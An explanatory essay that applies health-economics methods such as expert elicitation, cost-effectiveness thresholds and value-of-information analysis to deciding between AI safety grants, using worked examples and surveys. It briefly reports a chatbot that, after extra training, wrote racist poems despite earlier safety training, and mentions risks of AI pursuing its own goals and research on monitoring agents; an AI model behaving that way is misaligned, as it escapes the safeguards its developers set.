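Few people could say confidently that the chance of adoption is 0.4 rather than 0.5, but at 0.5 the research has the same estimated benefit as the safeguards, 100 units. If all three estimates are slightly too high, the result is four times as large as if all three are slightly too low.

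There is some evidence on each step, but none of it gives a numerical estimate. Researchers clearly disagree about the second step. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of Resolution, a nonprofit launched in 2026 to work on alignment, told Tom Reed in a June 2026 interview that he expects a "phase shift" when AI systems pass human ability. All of today's evidence comes from before that point. Irving described a DeepMind chatbot that researchers had trained to answer factual questions without racist remarks. After they also trained it to write poetry, it stayed polite on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Shah and colleagues, by contrast, assume that general abilities won't jump suddenly as developers add computing power and research effort. If so, researchers can test each method on the next generation of models and correct it before the one after.

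On adoption, Shah and colleagues prefer methods that developers can easily add to current training, partly because they think powerful systems could plausibly arrive by 2030. They are unsure whether approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees will be ready in time. Resolution itself wrote at its launch that no nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet changed how developers train the largest models. A funder might therefore assign theory a higher probability of success than ordinary experiments at the second step and a lower one at the third.

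### Asking experts for probabilities

When health agencies lack data for a number in their models, they can ask experts. But people tend to stay too close to the first figure they hear and to overestimate the chance of outcomes they hope for. This optimism is a serious problem for research grants, because the people who know most about a research area usually work in it. Structured expert elicitation is a set procedure for limiting such errors and turning experts' beliefs into probabilities.

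Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) compared 16 sets of guidelines in *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*. The guidelines agreed on using five to ten experts, testing the questions beforehand, breaking hard questions into smaller ones, asking for written reasons, and collecting the experts' answers before combining them. Bojke and colleagues recommend choosing experts for their knowledge of the subject rather than their statistical skill, so organisers often have to train them first to express a belief as a range of probabilities. Asking separately for the lowest plausible value, the highest and the middle one helps, because people who give a range in one go tend to make it too narrow.

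Some procedures also test the experts. In Cooke's classical method, which *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes, experts answer calibration questions whose answers the organisers already know. In one study, experts forecasting how often bacteria would resist particular antibiotics first gave ranges for ten resistance rates from past years. Experts whose ranges were accurate and reasonably narrow then got more weight in the forecast. Suppose one expert puts a probability at 20 percent and another at 60 percent. A simple average is 40 percent, but if the first expert did much better on the test and gets three times the weight, the pooled answer is 30 percent. In other procedures, experts first answer alone, then see each other's answers without names, discuss them, and either revise their own or agree on a joint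 one.

Bojke and colleagues found little experimental evidence that any of these choices works better than the alternatives. Health agencies often skip the procedures. Soares and colleagues cite a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, of which 23 relied on expert opinion and only four explained how the company had collected it.

AI safety funders could use calibration questions for the adoption step, such as asking experts which 2023 safety methods developers were using two years later, and check the answers. No comparable questions exist for the step from current systems to superhuman ones. An expert who predicts next year's models well may still be wrong about superhuman systems.

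### What surveys of specialists have found

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) asked specialists for ratings instead of probabilities. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on AI reliability and security, and 53 did so, each rating only areas they knew. Respondents scored two statements about each area from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree): that solving its problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They multiplied the two average scores to get a total out of 25 and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings for each statement.

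| Research area | Rank | Importance (raters) | Progress for $10M (raters) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 1 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Detecting hidden or unmeasured abilities | 6 | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 39 | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 |
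| Verifiable and robust AI designs | 45 | 3.92 (12) | 3.33 (12) | 13.06 |
| Defending against jailbreaks and similar attacks | 51 | 3.75 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 12.19 |
| Decision theory and rational agency | 53 | 3.70 (10) | 3.20 (10) | 11.84 |
| Mathematics of how training finds solutions | 76 | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 |

Tests and monitoring fill most of the top places, and theory is mostly in the lower half. But this doesn't show a preference for proven safeguards over research on future systems. Defences against jailbreaks, the best-tested type of AI safeguard, scored almost the same as decision theory, one of the most abstract areas on the list.

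The ratings also depend on the question's limit of $10 million and two years, which O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge puts long projects at a disadvantage. Respondents rated several areas high on importance but low on the progress possible within that limit, including securing a model's files and extracting the knowledge that models contain. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026), written with RAND and informed by more than 20 experts, similarly reports that many of the most important priorities in AI security are among the hardest to carry out.

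Respondents agreed much more on some topics than on others. Ratings for monitoring AI agents typically differed from their average by about 0.7 points, while ratings for verifiable AI designs typically differed from their average of 3.92 by about 1.7 points. On a five-point scale, a spread of 1.7 means that some respondents strongly agreed and others strongly disagreed, so the average doesn't represent either group's view.

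A newer survey, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, directly asked 59 people about resources in February 2026, before a meeting on existential risk. Respondents could choose up to three of 14 fields that most needed significantly more resources. Only 15 percent picked technical safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy, policy and governance ranked highest. The question was about extra resources, so a respondent could consider technical research vital and still leave it out. Commenters objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and had recommended essays on some of the topics. One of the organisers replied that many attendees had formed their opinions beforehand.

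The same respondents' estimates of the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses power before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with a median of 25 percent. If a funder sets the headroom for research on future systems in proportion to that risk, the headroom varies by up to a factor of 19 depending on whose estimate the funder uses.

Experts disagreed more deeply in a larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In it, 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds and saw summaries of each other's views between rounds. On the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, some considered a catastrophe unlikely but potentially very fast, while others thought the idea implausible with current types of AI. One expert expected today's practical approaches to reduce the risk only "by a relatively small amount". Because the study covers risks rather than research areas,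 it helps estimate the size of the benefit but provides little information about the three steps.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Only three respondents rated the importance of the top area in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 4, the area would have dropped to third. Four of the top five areas had only three or four raters, and the three lowest-ranked areas had three each. Averages of a few answers vary more by chance, so areas with few raters tend to rank near the top or bottom.

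The option with the highest estimate is usually overestimated, even when the estimates are unbiased. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Suppose ten research programmes would each avert exactly 20 units, and a funder's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 35 on average, so a funder who picks that programme will expect about 35 units and get 20.

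The usual correction combines the estimate with a prior, which is what the funder would expect from a programme of this type before looking at its details. For bell-shaped errors and priors, the formula is:

**corrected value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean**

**w = prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)**

The prior variance measures how much programmes of this type differ in their true benefit, and the error variance measures how unreliable the estimate is. If a new programme, separate from the worked example, has an estimate of 80 units, a prior mean of 20 and equal prior and error variances, the weight on the estimate, w, is 0.5 and the corrected value is 0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20 = 50 units.

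The correction can change which option ranks first. Suppose a well-tested safeguard has an estimate of 60 units and the same prior, but its error variance is only a ninth of the prior variance. Its w is 0.9, so its corrected value is 56 units, which is higher than the research's. If both estimates were equally unreliable, the correction would shrink them by the same proportion and leave their order unchanged. The curse therefore matters most when a funder has measured the benefit of one option but has to guess the benefit of the other.

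A sceptical prior can also be wrong. If programmes of this type average 60 units, the research is worth 70, and a funder who assumed 20 has made a worse error than the one the correction was meant to fix. A bell-shaped prior is also doubtful for research, because if most programmes achieve nothing and a few avert thousands of units, the formula will make the estimates for those few too low.

The past record doesn't settle which prior is right, because specialists disagree about it even in hindsight. In *Dan Braun's Shortform*, Braun (2026) praised people who had tried ambitious AI safety research that did not work out. Another user, Buck, replied that work on reverse-engineering AI models had probably been bad for the field, because of what its researchers could have done instead, and that they should have claimed progress more carefully. A funder can still calculate how optimistic the prior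 would have to be to change the decision. In the small example, the research exceeds the safeguard's 56 units only if its prior mean is above 32.

### Resolution's bets

The organisation Resolution is a real example of what these estimates involve. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Timaeus, a research group, launched it in June 2026. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Coefficient Giving has granted it $160 million, part of which is conditional.

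Resolution describes its programme as a portfolio of bets, "all of which could fail". One is debate, a training method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can decide which is right. Researchers would try to prove, under simplifying assumptions, that with enough training and data the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level. They don't expect to prove this for real neural networks, but they hope to bring actual training closer to those assumptions. Another bet is singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. The two could support each other. A proof that debate has a safe outcome is useless if training never reaches that outcome, and a theory of learning might show whether it does.

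Resolution's main reason is that experiments on today's models can't justify confidence about superhuman ones before developers build them. RESI, a nonprofit institute founded by researchers from cryptography and other fields, similarly argues that testing can find failures but can't establish that important classes of problems are absent. Resolution also thinks that AI companies pursue too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. It sees an opportunity in automation because AI systems had recently made real progress in mathematics, including settling a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. A proof also gives researchers a way to check automated work that an experiment alone does not.

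A portfolio helps most if its bets succeed or fail independently. Five independent bets with a 10 percent chance each would give a 41 percent chance of at least one success. But Resolution's bets share some conditions, such as having enough time. If all five needed one condition that had a 50 percent chance of being met, and each then had an independent 20 percent chance of success, each bet would still have a 10 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one success would fall to 34 percent.

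Resolution's launch post says its staff are not confident that automation will work soon enough. A team member wrote in *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* that their work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon.

Early results could change the estimate at each step. A theorem would do little to raise the chance of an answer unless its assumptions came close to how developers train models. The second step would look more likely to succeed if experiments confirmed a surprising prediction the theory had made about larger models. The clearest sign of adoption would be a developer changing its training because of the work. Papers and proofs that lead to none of this are only surrogate outcomes.

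Failure is harder to recognise because Resolution also counts some negative results as successes. Resolution states in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* (July 2026) that it will either make progress or look for evidence of why alignment is hard. Irving told Reed that useful work might show that one family of training methods runs into a fundamental obstacle. Companies would then know what to abandon, or governments would have a reason to slow AI development. Counting such results as benefits is reasonable, but the three-step chain leaves them out. If the research in the worked example averted an average of about 22 units in the 92 percent of cases where it fails, its expected benefit would rise from 80 to 100.

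However, proving that a method can't work is very different from going three years without a result. To distinguish the two, a funder could ask Resolution to write down in advance which obstacles would count as findings, who would act on those findings, and what would lead it to abandon a line of research.

### When safety research makes AI more capable

Research meant to make AI safer can also make it more powerful. Irving helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Resolution calls it today's primary alignment technique, but it also made chatbots much more useful and easier to sell. One respondent to the survey by O'Brien and colleagues worried that research in its top-ranked area, forecasting new abilities, would help developers produce them, which could cancel out the safety benefit. A better theory of how neural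 networks learn, one of Resolution's aims, might show companies how to train them faster.

If safety research causes harm by speeding up AI, HTA would treat that harm like a drug's side effects and subtract it from the benefit. Side effects matter a lot for research that is unlikely to succeed because they can occur even when it fails. In the worked example, research that reliably caused 10 units of harm would have an expected benefit of 70 units instead of 80. Its chance of success would have to rise from 8 to 9 percent to make up for the harm.

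Some organisations try to avoid the problem by choosing their topics. According to its *Research Projects*, the Center for AI Safety does not pursue research that improves safety by improving a model's general capabilities. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking whether a result could be misused or speed up dangerous work. Defenders of safety research can also argue that AI companies, which spend far more on capabilities than any nonprofit, would probably find most of the same capability improvements soon afterwards, so the only harm comes from getting them a little earlier.

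That reply is weaker for new theory than for small engineering gains. Resolution argues that companies neglect theory. If so, they are less likely to find its results soon on their own. Such neglect would make the research more valuable for safety, but it would also make any help the research gives to capabilities harder to dismiss.

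## What a grant displaces

In the worked example, the funder chooses the safeguards over the research programme because its threshold is $1 million per unit of harm averted. At $2 million per unit, the research would pass, because it would need to avert only 50 units to justify its $100 million and it averts 80 on average. The choice of threshold can therefore matter as much as the estimates of benefit. Health economists have two ways of setting the threshold.

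### Two kinds of threshold

A health service with a fixed budget can pay for a new drug only by doing less of something else. One kind of cost-effectiveness threshold measures this opportunity cost, the benefit lost when money goes to one thing instead of the best alternative. It is the amount that would have produced one QALY in the care the service gives up. The other kind is the amount people are willing to pay for a QALY, which economists estimate from surveys or everyday choices, such as taking dangerous work for extra pay.

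Willingness to pay for a QALY can differ widely from the cost of producing one. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment*, by Lomas, Ochalek and Faria, reports that British government guidance put willingness to pay at £60,000 per QALY and the cost of producing a QALY in the NHS at £15,000. The Treasury has since raised the £60,000 figure to £70,000, according to *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, an article by the drug companies' trade body, the Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry (ABPI).

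A gap this wide is an argument for a bigger health budget, because an extra £15,000 of NHS spending would buy a QALY that people value at £60,000. But NICE can't enlarge the budget. Suppose it approves a drug that costs £40,000 per QALY because people value a QALY at £60,000. For each QALY the drug provides, the NHS has to cut £40,000 of other care that would have produced about 2.7 QALYs, so patients as a group are worse off. Willingness to pay helps a government decide how large the budget should be, but once the budget is fixed, the test for a drug is what the money would otherwise have achieved.

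### Estimating what the NHS gives up

Nobody can see which care the NHS drops to pay for a particular drug. One hospital may let a waiting list grow, and another may give nurses less time with each patient. In *Methods for the estimation of the … cost-effectiveness threshold* (2015), a report on NICE's threshold, Claxton, Martin and colleagues therefore estimated the average effect of having slightly more or less money. England then had 152 local health bodies, called primary care trusts, which recorded their spending in 23 categories such as cancer and mental health. They compared spending in 2008 with deaths from 2008 to 2010.

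The NHS gives more money to areas with more illness, so a simple comparison would suggest that spending causes deaths. The economists had to find differences in spending unrelated to local health. A later study, *The impact of different types of NHS expenditure on health* (Martin, Claxton and colleagues, 2023), used one that arises when the government revises its formula for dividing the budget. The government moves areas to their new amounts over several years, and in the meantime some areas have more money than they need according to the formula and others have less. If the first group then has fewer deaths than similar areas in the second, the extra money is a likely reason.

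Claxton and colleagues then converted deaths into QALYs. Only 11 of the 23 categories had usable data on deaths, and none had good local data on quality of life. They assumed that spending reduced a disease's whole burden, including pain and disability, by the same percentage as it reduced the years of life lost to that disease. They applied an average of these effects to the other 12 categories.

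The estimate was £12,936 per QALY, which means that £10 million of NHS spending produces about 773 QALYs. Claxton and colleagues put the probability that the true figure is below £20,000 at 89 percent, and below £30,000 at 97 percent. They also found that spending affected health more in areas under financial pressure. In their 2013 draft, *Methods for the Estimation of the NICE Cost Effectiveness Threshold*, they concluded that an expensive new treatment should be held to a lower threshold than a cheap one because it forces larger cuts.

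Later estimates by some of the same economists are mostly similar or lower. In *Estimating the Marginal Productivity of the English National Health Service*, Lomas, Martin and Claxton found between £5,000 and £15,000 per QALY for 2003 to 2012. Martin and colleagues found about £6,000 to £7,000 for 2016/17.

Economists at the Office of Health Economics (OHE), a research organisation, accept that NICE's threshold should equal the displacement figure but dispute the estimate. In *Critique of CHE Research Paper 81* (2013), Barnsley and colleagues argued that differences between areas at one point in time may not show what a single area would do if its budget fell. They also objected that the estimate used observed deaths but had to rely on assumptions about the effects on quality of life.

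The estimates depend heavily on that assumption. *The cost-per-QALY threshold in England* (2023), a paper by economists at Imperial College London and OHE, reports that in one of the later studies, 72 percent of the estimated QALYs came from better quality of life rather than longer life. If spending were only half as good at improving quality of life as at preventing deaths, that study's estimate would rise to £22,497. Another assumption in the original work is that someone whose death the NHS prevents lives for another 4.5 years on average. If they lived for two years instead, the £12,936 estimate would rise to £29,314.

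Claxton and colleagues had themselves calculated that last figure as an upper bound. Their lower bound was £2,018, on the assumption that a year's spending keeps helping patients for as long as they are ill. They thought their central estimate was more likely too high than too low. The critics have shown that a figure between £20,000 and £30,000 is possible, but only under particular assumptions.

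### How approving good drugs can lower total health

NICE's own range started as a description of the prices it had accepted in its early years, not as a finding from studies of this kind, and it stayed at £20,000–£30,000 per QALY for two decades. In April 2026 it rose to £25,000–£35,000. The government had agreed to the increase as part of a trade deal in which the United States promised not to impose tariffs on British medicines. NICE expects to approve three to five more medicines or uses of medicines a year as a result. In *NICE's new cost-effectiveness threshold*, OHE welcomed a formal way of changing the threshold but asked whether any evidence supported the new numbers.

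The whole range is well above £12,936. The invented drug in the first section added 1.5 QALYs for £36,000, a net benefit of 0.3 QALYs at a threshold of £30,000. If the NHS produces a QALY for £15,000, the drug's users still gain 1.5 QALYs, but other patients lose the 2.4 QALYs that the £36,000 would have bought elsewhere, so the net benefit is −0.9 QALYs.

Naci, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Population-health impact of new drugs recommended by the National Institute for Health*, did this calculation for 183 drugs. They estimated that the drugs added 3.75 million QALYs and cost the NHS an extra £75.1 billion. At £15,000 per QALY, spending that money on other care would have produced 5 million QALYs, so the drugs lowered total health by about 1.25 million QALYs.

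This result depends on the disputed displacement figure. The drugs cost about £20,000 per QALY on average, so they improved total health if other NHS care costs more than that per QALY and reduced it if other care costs less.

| Cost of a QALY in other NHS care | QALYs the £75.1 billion would have produced | Net effect of the new drugs |
|---|---|---|
| £7,000 | 10.7 million | −7.0 million |
| £15,000 | 5.0 million | −1.25 million |
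| £20,000 | 3.75 million | about 0 |
| £30,000 | 2.5 million | +1.25 million |

The trade deal has also started an argument about whether the extra spending displaces anything. The ABPI wrote in *Time to emphasise the economics in health economics* that the money would not exist without the deal, so other NHS services lose nothing. But the health department told The Pharmaceutical Journal (*NICE medicines thresholds*) that the money would come from a budget increase it had already received. The department could have spent that increase on something else, so the extra spending has an opportunity cost even if no existing service closes.

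In *Health costs of the UK-US trade deal on pharmaceuticals* (July 2026), Cross, Claxton and Hill estimated that the deal would divert £44.7 billion by 2036 and lead to about 229,000 excess deaths. A reply, *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?*, objected that the estimate counts the care patients lose but not the benefit of the medicines they gain. The reply also applied the same method to recent pay rises for hospital doctors and got 110,000 to 130,000 deaths.

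The first objection is strong, because a net benefit depends on what is gained as well as what is displaced. The second is weaker, because a pay rise from a fixed budget does displace care. The industry's figures can instead leave out what is displaced. Marshall (2026), in *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say*, reported an ABPI estimate in November that counts the patients who gain, but a net figure would have to subtract those who lose.

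### Jones's argument for spending more on AI risk

The best-known economic case for more AI safety spending uses the other kind of threshold. Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, starts from the calculation in the first section. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the $85,000 the American economy produces per person in a year. If the risk arrives sometime in the next 20 years, paying about 5 percent of GDP every year to remove it could be worthwhile.

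That assumes the money works. To allow for spending that only partly works, Jones builds a model in which people choose between consuming their income and using some of it to reduce the risk. The best level of spending satisfies:

**spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of a life**

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones suggests 0.01 as a cautious figure. The risk is 1 percent, and a life is valued at $10 million, or about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent.

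Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was best in 65 percent of them, and spending nothing was best in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was small and money did little to reduce it. These results give no weight to future generations. When Jones gave future generations a modest weight, spending at least 1 percent was best in 84 percent of simulations. In the published version, Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent can be justified in most of the scenarios considered.

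The January 2025 draft, which contains these simulations, seems to mix units. People in the model pay for about ten years, but the value of a life is measured in single years of consumption. Measured in ten-year periods, that value would be 18 instead of 180, and the 1.8 percent would become 0.18 percent.

The draft's central case assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1 percent risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove 0.25 percentage points. Spending 1 percent of GDP a year for ten years would then cost about $8,500 per person and lower the risk by about 0.033 percentage points. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $3,300 per person, so the benefit would exceed the cost only if the original risk were above roughly 2.5 percent.

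Many specialists think the risk is larger. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. The conclusion may therefore be right, but only if the risk is larger, the spending is more effective or future generations are given some weight. Any estimate of how well the spending works is a guess, as it is for the research programme in the worked example.

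### Cheaper ways to save a life

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected to Jones's argument by pointing to charities that save a life for about $5,000. The $100,000 that Jones would pay to remove one American's 1 percent risk of death saves a hundredth of a life on average. The same money would save about 20 lives if it went to such a charity.

Jones compares spending on AI safety with what Americans would otherwise buy for themselves. A donor who would otherwise pay for malaria nets gives up much more by funding AI safety, so $10 million a life is too high a threshold for that donor.

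AI safety work could still meet a threshold of $5,000 per life saved. Jones counts only American lives, but a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill about 8 billion people. At $5,000 a life, a charity could save 200,000 people with $1 billion, if its cost per life didn't rise as it grew. To save as many on average, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.0025 percentage points, or 1 in 40,000. Some funders will find a reduction of that size easy to believe, but no experiment can confirm it. A funder who also counts future generations would accept a smaller reduction.

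Another possible reply, which the commenter mentioned, is that proven health programmes may run into bottlenecks as they grow. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, and the cheapest charities could not spend close to that much and still save a life for every $5,000. This limit matters for a national budget but hardly at all for a donor with $10 million.

The post's author replied that Jones was writing for governments, which already value their own citizens' lives at $10 million each. That fairly describes how governments decide. Jones and the commenter can both be right, because a government that raises taxes takes the money mostly from private consumption, while a foundation takes it from other grants.

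For the same reason, Jones's result is of little help in dividing a fixed AI safety budget. Suppose the funder in the worked example would pay up to $5 million for each unit of harm averted, a figure invented for this comparison. The safeguards would be worth $500 million and the research $400 million on average, and each costs $100 million. Both look like excellent purchases, but the funder can buy only one. Jones's model also uses a single figure for the effectiveness of all spending on AI risk, so it can't be used to tell a good safety programme from a bad one.

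### The displaced grant in the worked example

With a fixed budget, the funder should subtract what the displaced grant would have achieved from what the new grant would achieve. If funding the research means giving up the safeguards, the result is the net loss of 20 units from the first section. If the displaced grant would have averted only 60 units, the result is a net gain of 20.

| Harm the displaced grant would have averted | Implied threshold per unit | Net benefit of the research |
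|---|---|---|
| 100 units | $1 million | −20 units |
| 80 units | $1.25 million | 0 units |
| 60 units | $1.67 million | +20 units |

Funding one project may displace another funder's grant instead of the alternative the first funder was considering. Suppose the safeguards avert 100 units of harm and the research averts 80. If the first foundation does not fund the safeguards, a second foundation will, and will drop a grant that averts 60 units to pay for them. If the first foundation funds the safeguards, the two foundations together avert 100 + 60 = 160 units. If it funds the research, they avert 80 + 100 = 180. The research is the better choice here, although the safeguards avert more harm.

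This gives funders a reason to tell each other what they plan to support, and to favour work that others are unlikely to pay for. But a funder who wrongly assumes that someone else will cover the safeguards may leave them unfunded.

Restrictions on how money can be spent also change what a grant displaces. Lomas and colleagues give the example of Malawi, where foreign donors pay for much of the health care through programmes for particular purposes. A donor to AI safety might similarly offer money only for theory. An organisation that spends this money on one theory project takes nothing away from safeguards, so it should compare the project only with other theory projects. The donor chose the restriction, so it should still compare the project with everything else the money could have funded.

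Claxton's method can't supply the displacement figure for AI safety because it needs many areas with different budgets and a common outcome such as deaths. AI safety has a few large funders and no agreed outcome. A funder could instead look at the weakest grants it approved and the strongest ones it turned down. If assessors estimated the benefit of each in the same way, the funder could work out a rough cost per unit of harm averted. The estimates would be uncertain, but they would come from grants the funder could have made. A $100 million grant would displace more than the few weakest grants, so the funder would also have to assess stronger ones it approved.

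### Scarce researchers, assessors and computing power

Other shortages can be more limiting than a shortage of money. Lomas and colleagues note that a lack of health workers, clinics or equipment can create opportunity costs in poorer countries. A clinic with money for a new vaccine still has to take nurses away from other patients to give it.

If a resource is for sale and its supply can grow, its price already covers most of what others give up. This is often true of ordinary computing power for an independent research group, which can rent it and include the cost in its grant application. Access to an AI company's newest models before release is different because a grant usually can't buy it. Inside a company, safety experiments may also compete for chips with training runs and paying customers, which is the choice Gan's model describes.

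Experienced researchers are scarcer than their salaries suggest. According to Manifund's figures, the main funders expect to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, but it takes years to train someone who can lead a new line of research. If a grant pays for a new institute that hires its leaders from other safety groups, part of the institute's output replaces work those groups would have done. The funder should subtract the value of that work from the grant's estimated benefit.

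This can reverse a ranking. Suppose the safeguard programme in the worked example needs 50 experienced researchers and the research programme needs 20 (these numbers are also invented). Choosing the research leaves 30 people free to work elsewhere. If other groups have the money to hire them and their work there averts more than 20 units, the research is the better choice, because its 80 units plus theirs come to more than 100. If the research needed 50 people and the safeguards 20, the safeguards would be the better choice.

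People's skills matter as well as their number. A mathematician who works on alignment theory may be of little use to a team that builds filters, so funding the theory would take almost nothing from the filters. An engineer who can train large models is useful to both. Automation may make the supply of people less of a constraint, as Resolution hopes, but it would increase demand for computing power.

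A shortage of grant assessors is the easiest shortage to overlook because assessors barely appear in the budget. If an assessor spends 40 hours on a difficult theory proposal, a funder may have no time for four security proposals that need ten hours each, and it loses the benefit of any good ones among them. Large grants save assessors' time. Coefficient Giving could commit $160 million to Resolution with one assessment, whereas 160 grants of $1 million would need 160 assessments. A funder short of assessors may therefore prefer a few large organisations even when small projects would avert more harm per dollar. It can also pay another organisation to choose the small grants, which is worthwhile if the gain from better grants exceeds what the fee would have achieved elsewhere.

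## What it is worth to learn more before deciding

The funder in the worked example chooses the safeguards, which avert 100 units of harm, over research that averts 80 units on average. In the 8 percent of cases where the research would have succeeded, the safeguards avert 900 fewer units than the research would have. The funder could avoid that loss by finding out beforehand whether the research would work. Health economists use the term "value of information" for the expected gain from learning something before deciding, compared with deciding on present evidence. They calculate it to determine how much a health service should pay for another study.

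In 2020, ISPOR, the professional society for health economics and outcomes research, published two task force reports on these methods. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) introduces them to people who fund research or decide which treatments to adopt. *Value of Information Analytical Methods* (Rothery, Strong and Koffijberg, 2020) explains to analysts how to calculate four measures.

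### The four measures

In the formulas below, NB is the net benefit of an option, E is an average weighted by probability, and max picks the option with the highest value. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from removing all uncertainty before deciding:

**EVPI = E[max NB] − max E[NB]**

Analysts calculate E[max NB] by picking the best option in each possible case and then averaging the results. They calculate max E[NB] by averaging each option's net benefit over all the cases and then picking the best one, because a funder who decides now can't tell which case is real.

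Both programmes in the worked example cost $100 million, so the funder only needs to compare the harm they avert. With perfect information, the funder would choose the research in the 8 percent of cases where it succeeds and the safeguards in the other 92 percent. The expected harm averted is then 0.08 × 1,000 + 0.92 × 100 = 172 units. Without the information it is 100 units, so the EVPI is 72 units. At $1 million per unit, no study could be worth more than $72 million to this funder.

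The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the expected gain from learning one uncertain quantity, φ, while the others stay uncertain:

**EVPPI = E[max E(NB | φ)] − max E[NB]**

Here E(NB | φ) is the average net benefit of an option once the funder knows φ. The research programme's 8 percent chance of success is the product of three steps, and the funder might learn in advance about one of them, such as whether the answer would hold for later systems, which has a probability of 0.4. If it would hold, the research's chance of success rises to 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percent, and it averts 200 units on average. If it wouldn't, the funder chooses the safeguards, which avert 100. The expected result is 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 100 = 140 units, so the EVPPI is 140 − 100 = 40 units.

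Learning whether developers would adopt the answer is also worth 40 units, because that step has the same probability. Learning whether the research would answer its question, which has a probability of 0.5, is worth 30. The three values add up to more than the EVPI of 72 because they overlap. With any one of these answers, the funder would choose the research in every case where it succeeds.

In this example, checking a condition with probability p is worth 80 − 100p units, so the least likely condition is the most valuable to check. A condition that is at least 80 percent likely isn't worth checking, because confirming it would raise the research's expected benefit to 100 units at most, which is no better than the safeguards.

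Real studies leave some uncertainty. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from seeing the result, Y, of one particular study before deciding:

**EVSI = E[max E(NB | Y)] − max E[NB]**

Analysts calculate it before the study takes place, so they have to average over all the results the study might have. The last measure is the net benefit of the study, which health economists call the expected net benefit of sampling:

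**net benefit of a study = EVSI − cost of the study**

A study is worth doing if this number is positive. Analysts can also calculate it for several study sizes and choose the size with the highest value.

### A pilot for the research programme

Suppose the funder can pay $5 million for a pilot of the research programme. The pilot gives a positive result in 75 percent of cases where the research would succeed and in 10 percent of cases where it would fail. Like the rest of the example, these numbers are invented.

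| | Positive result | Negative result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research would succeed | 6.0% | 2.0% | 8% |
| Research would fail | 9.2% | 82.8% | 92% |
| Total | 15.2% | 84.8% | 100% |

After a positive result, the chance of success is 6.0 ÷ 15.2, or 39.5 percent. The research then averts about 395 units on average, so the funder should choose it, even though it is still more likely to fail than succeed. After a negative result, the chance of success is 2.4 percent, and the funder should choose the safeguards.

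With the pilot, the funder averts 0.06 × 1,000 + 0.848 × 100 = 144.8 units on average. The EVSI is therefore 44.8 units. The pilot's $5 million would have averted 5 units if the funder had spent it on safeguards, so the net gain is 39.8 units. This assumes the funder loses nothing by waiting for the result.

A weaker pilot gives a positive result in 60 percent of cases where the research would succeed and 50 percent where it would fail. A positive result then raises the chance of success from 8 to 9.4 percent. At that chance, the research would avert 94 units on average, still fewer than the safeguards. The funder would choose the safeguards whatever the result, so the $5 million spent on the pilot would be wasted.

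A positive result can change the decision only if it raises the chance of success above 10 percent. For that, positive results must be at least 1.28 times as common when the research would succeed as when it would fail. This ratio is 7.5 for the good pilot but only 1.2 for the weak one.

Learning more about a real charity can also be worth very little. *Value of Infomation, an example with GiveDirectly*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that finding out exactly how cost-effective GiveDirectly is would be worthwhile only if the funding at stake were 7 trillion times the cost of the research. GiveDirectly gives cash to people in poverty, and the other charities in the comparison have to look about ten times as cost-effective to earn GiveWell's recommendation, so the answer would almost never change where the money went.

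### How analysts calculate the values

A medical model may have dozens of uncertain inputs, such as death rates, prices and the quality of patients' lives. Analysts assign probabilities to the possible values of each input. A computer then draws a value for every input, calculates each treatment's net benefit, and repeats the process thousands of times.

To calculate the EVPI from these simulations, analysts take the net benefit of the best treatment in each draw and average it over all the draws. They then subtract the average net benefit of the treatment that does best overall. In 10,000 draws of the worked example, the research would succeed in about 800, and the average net benefit of the best choices would be close to 172 units.

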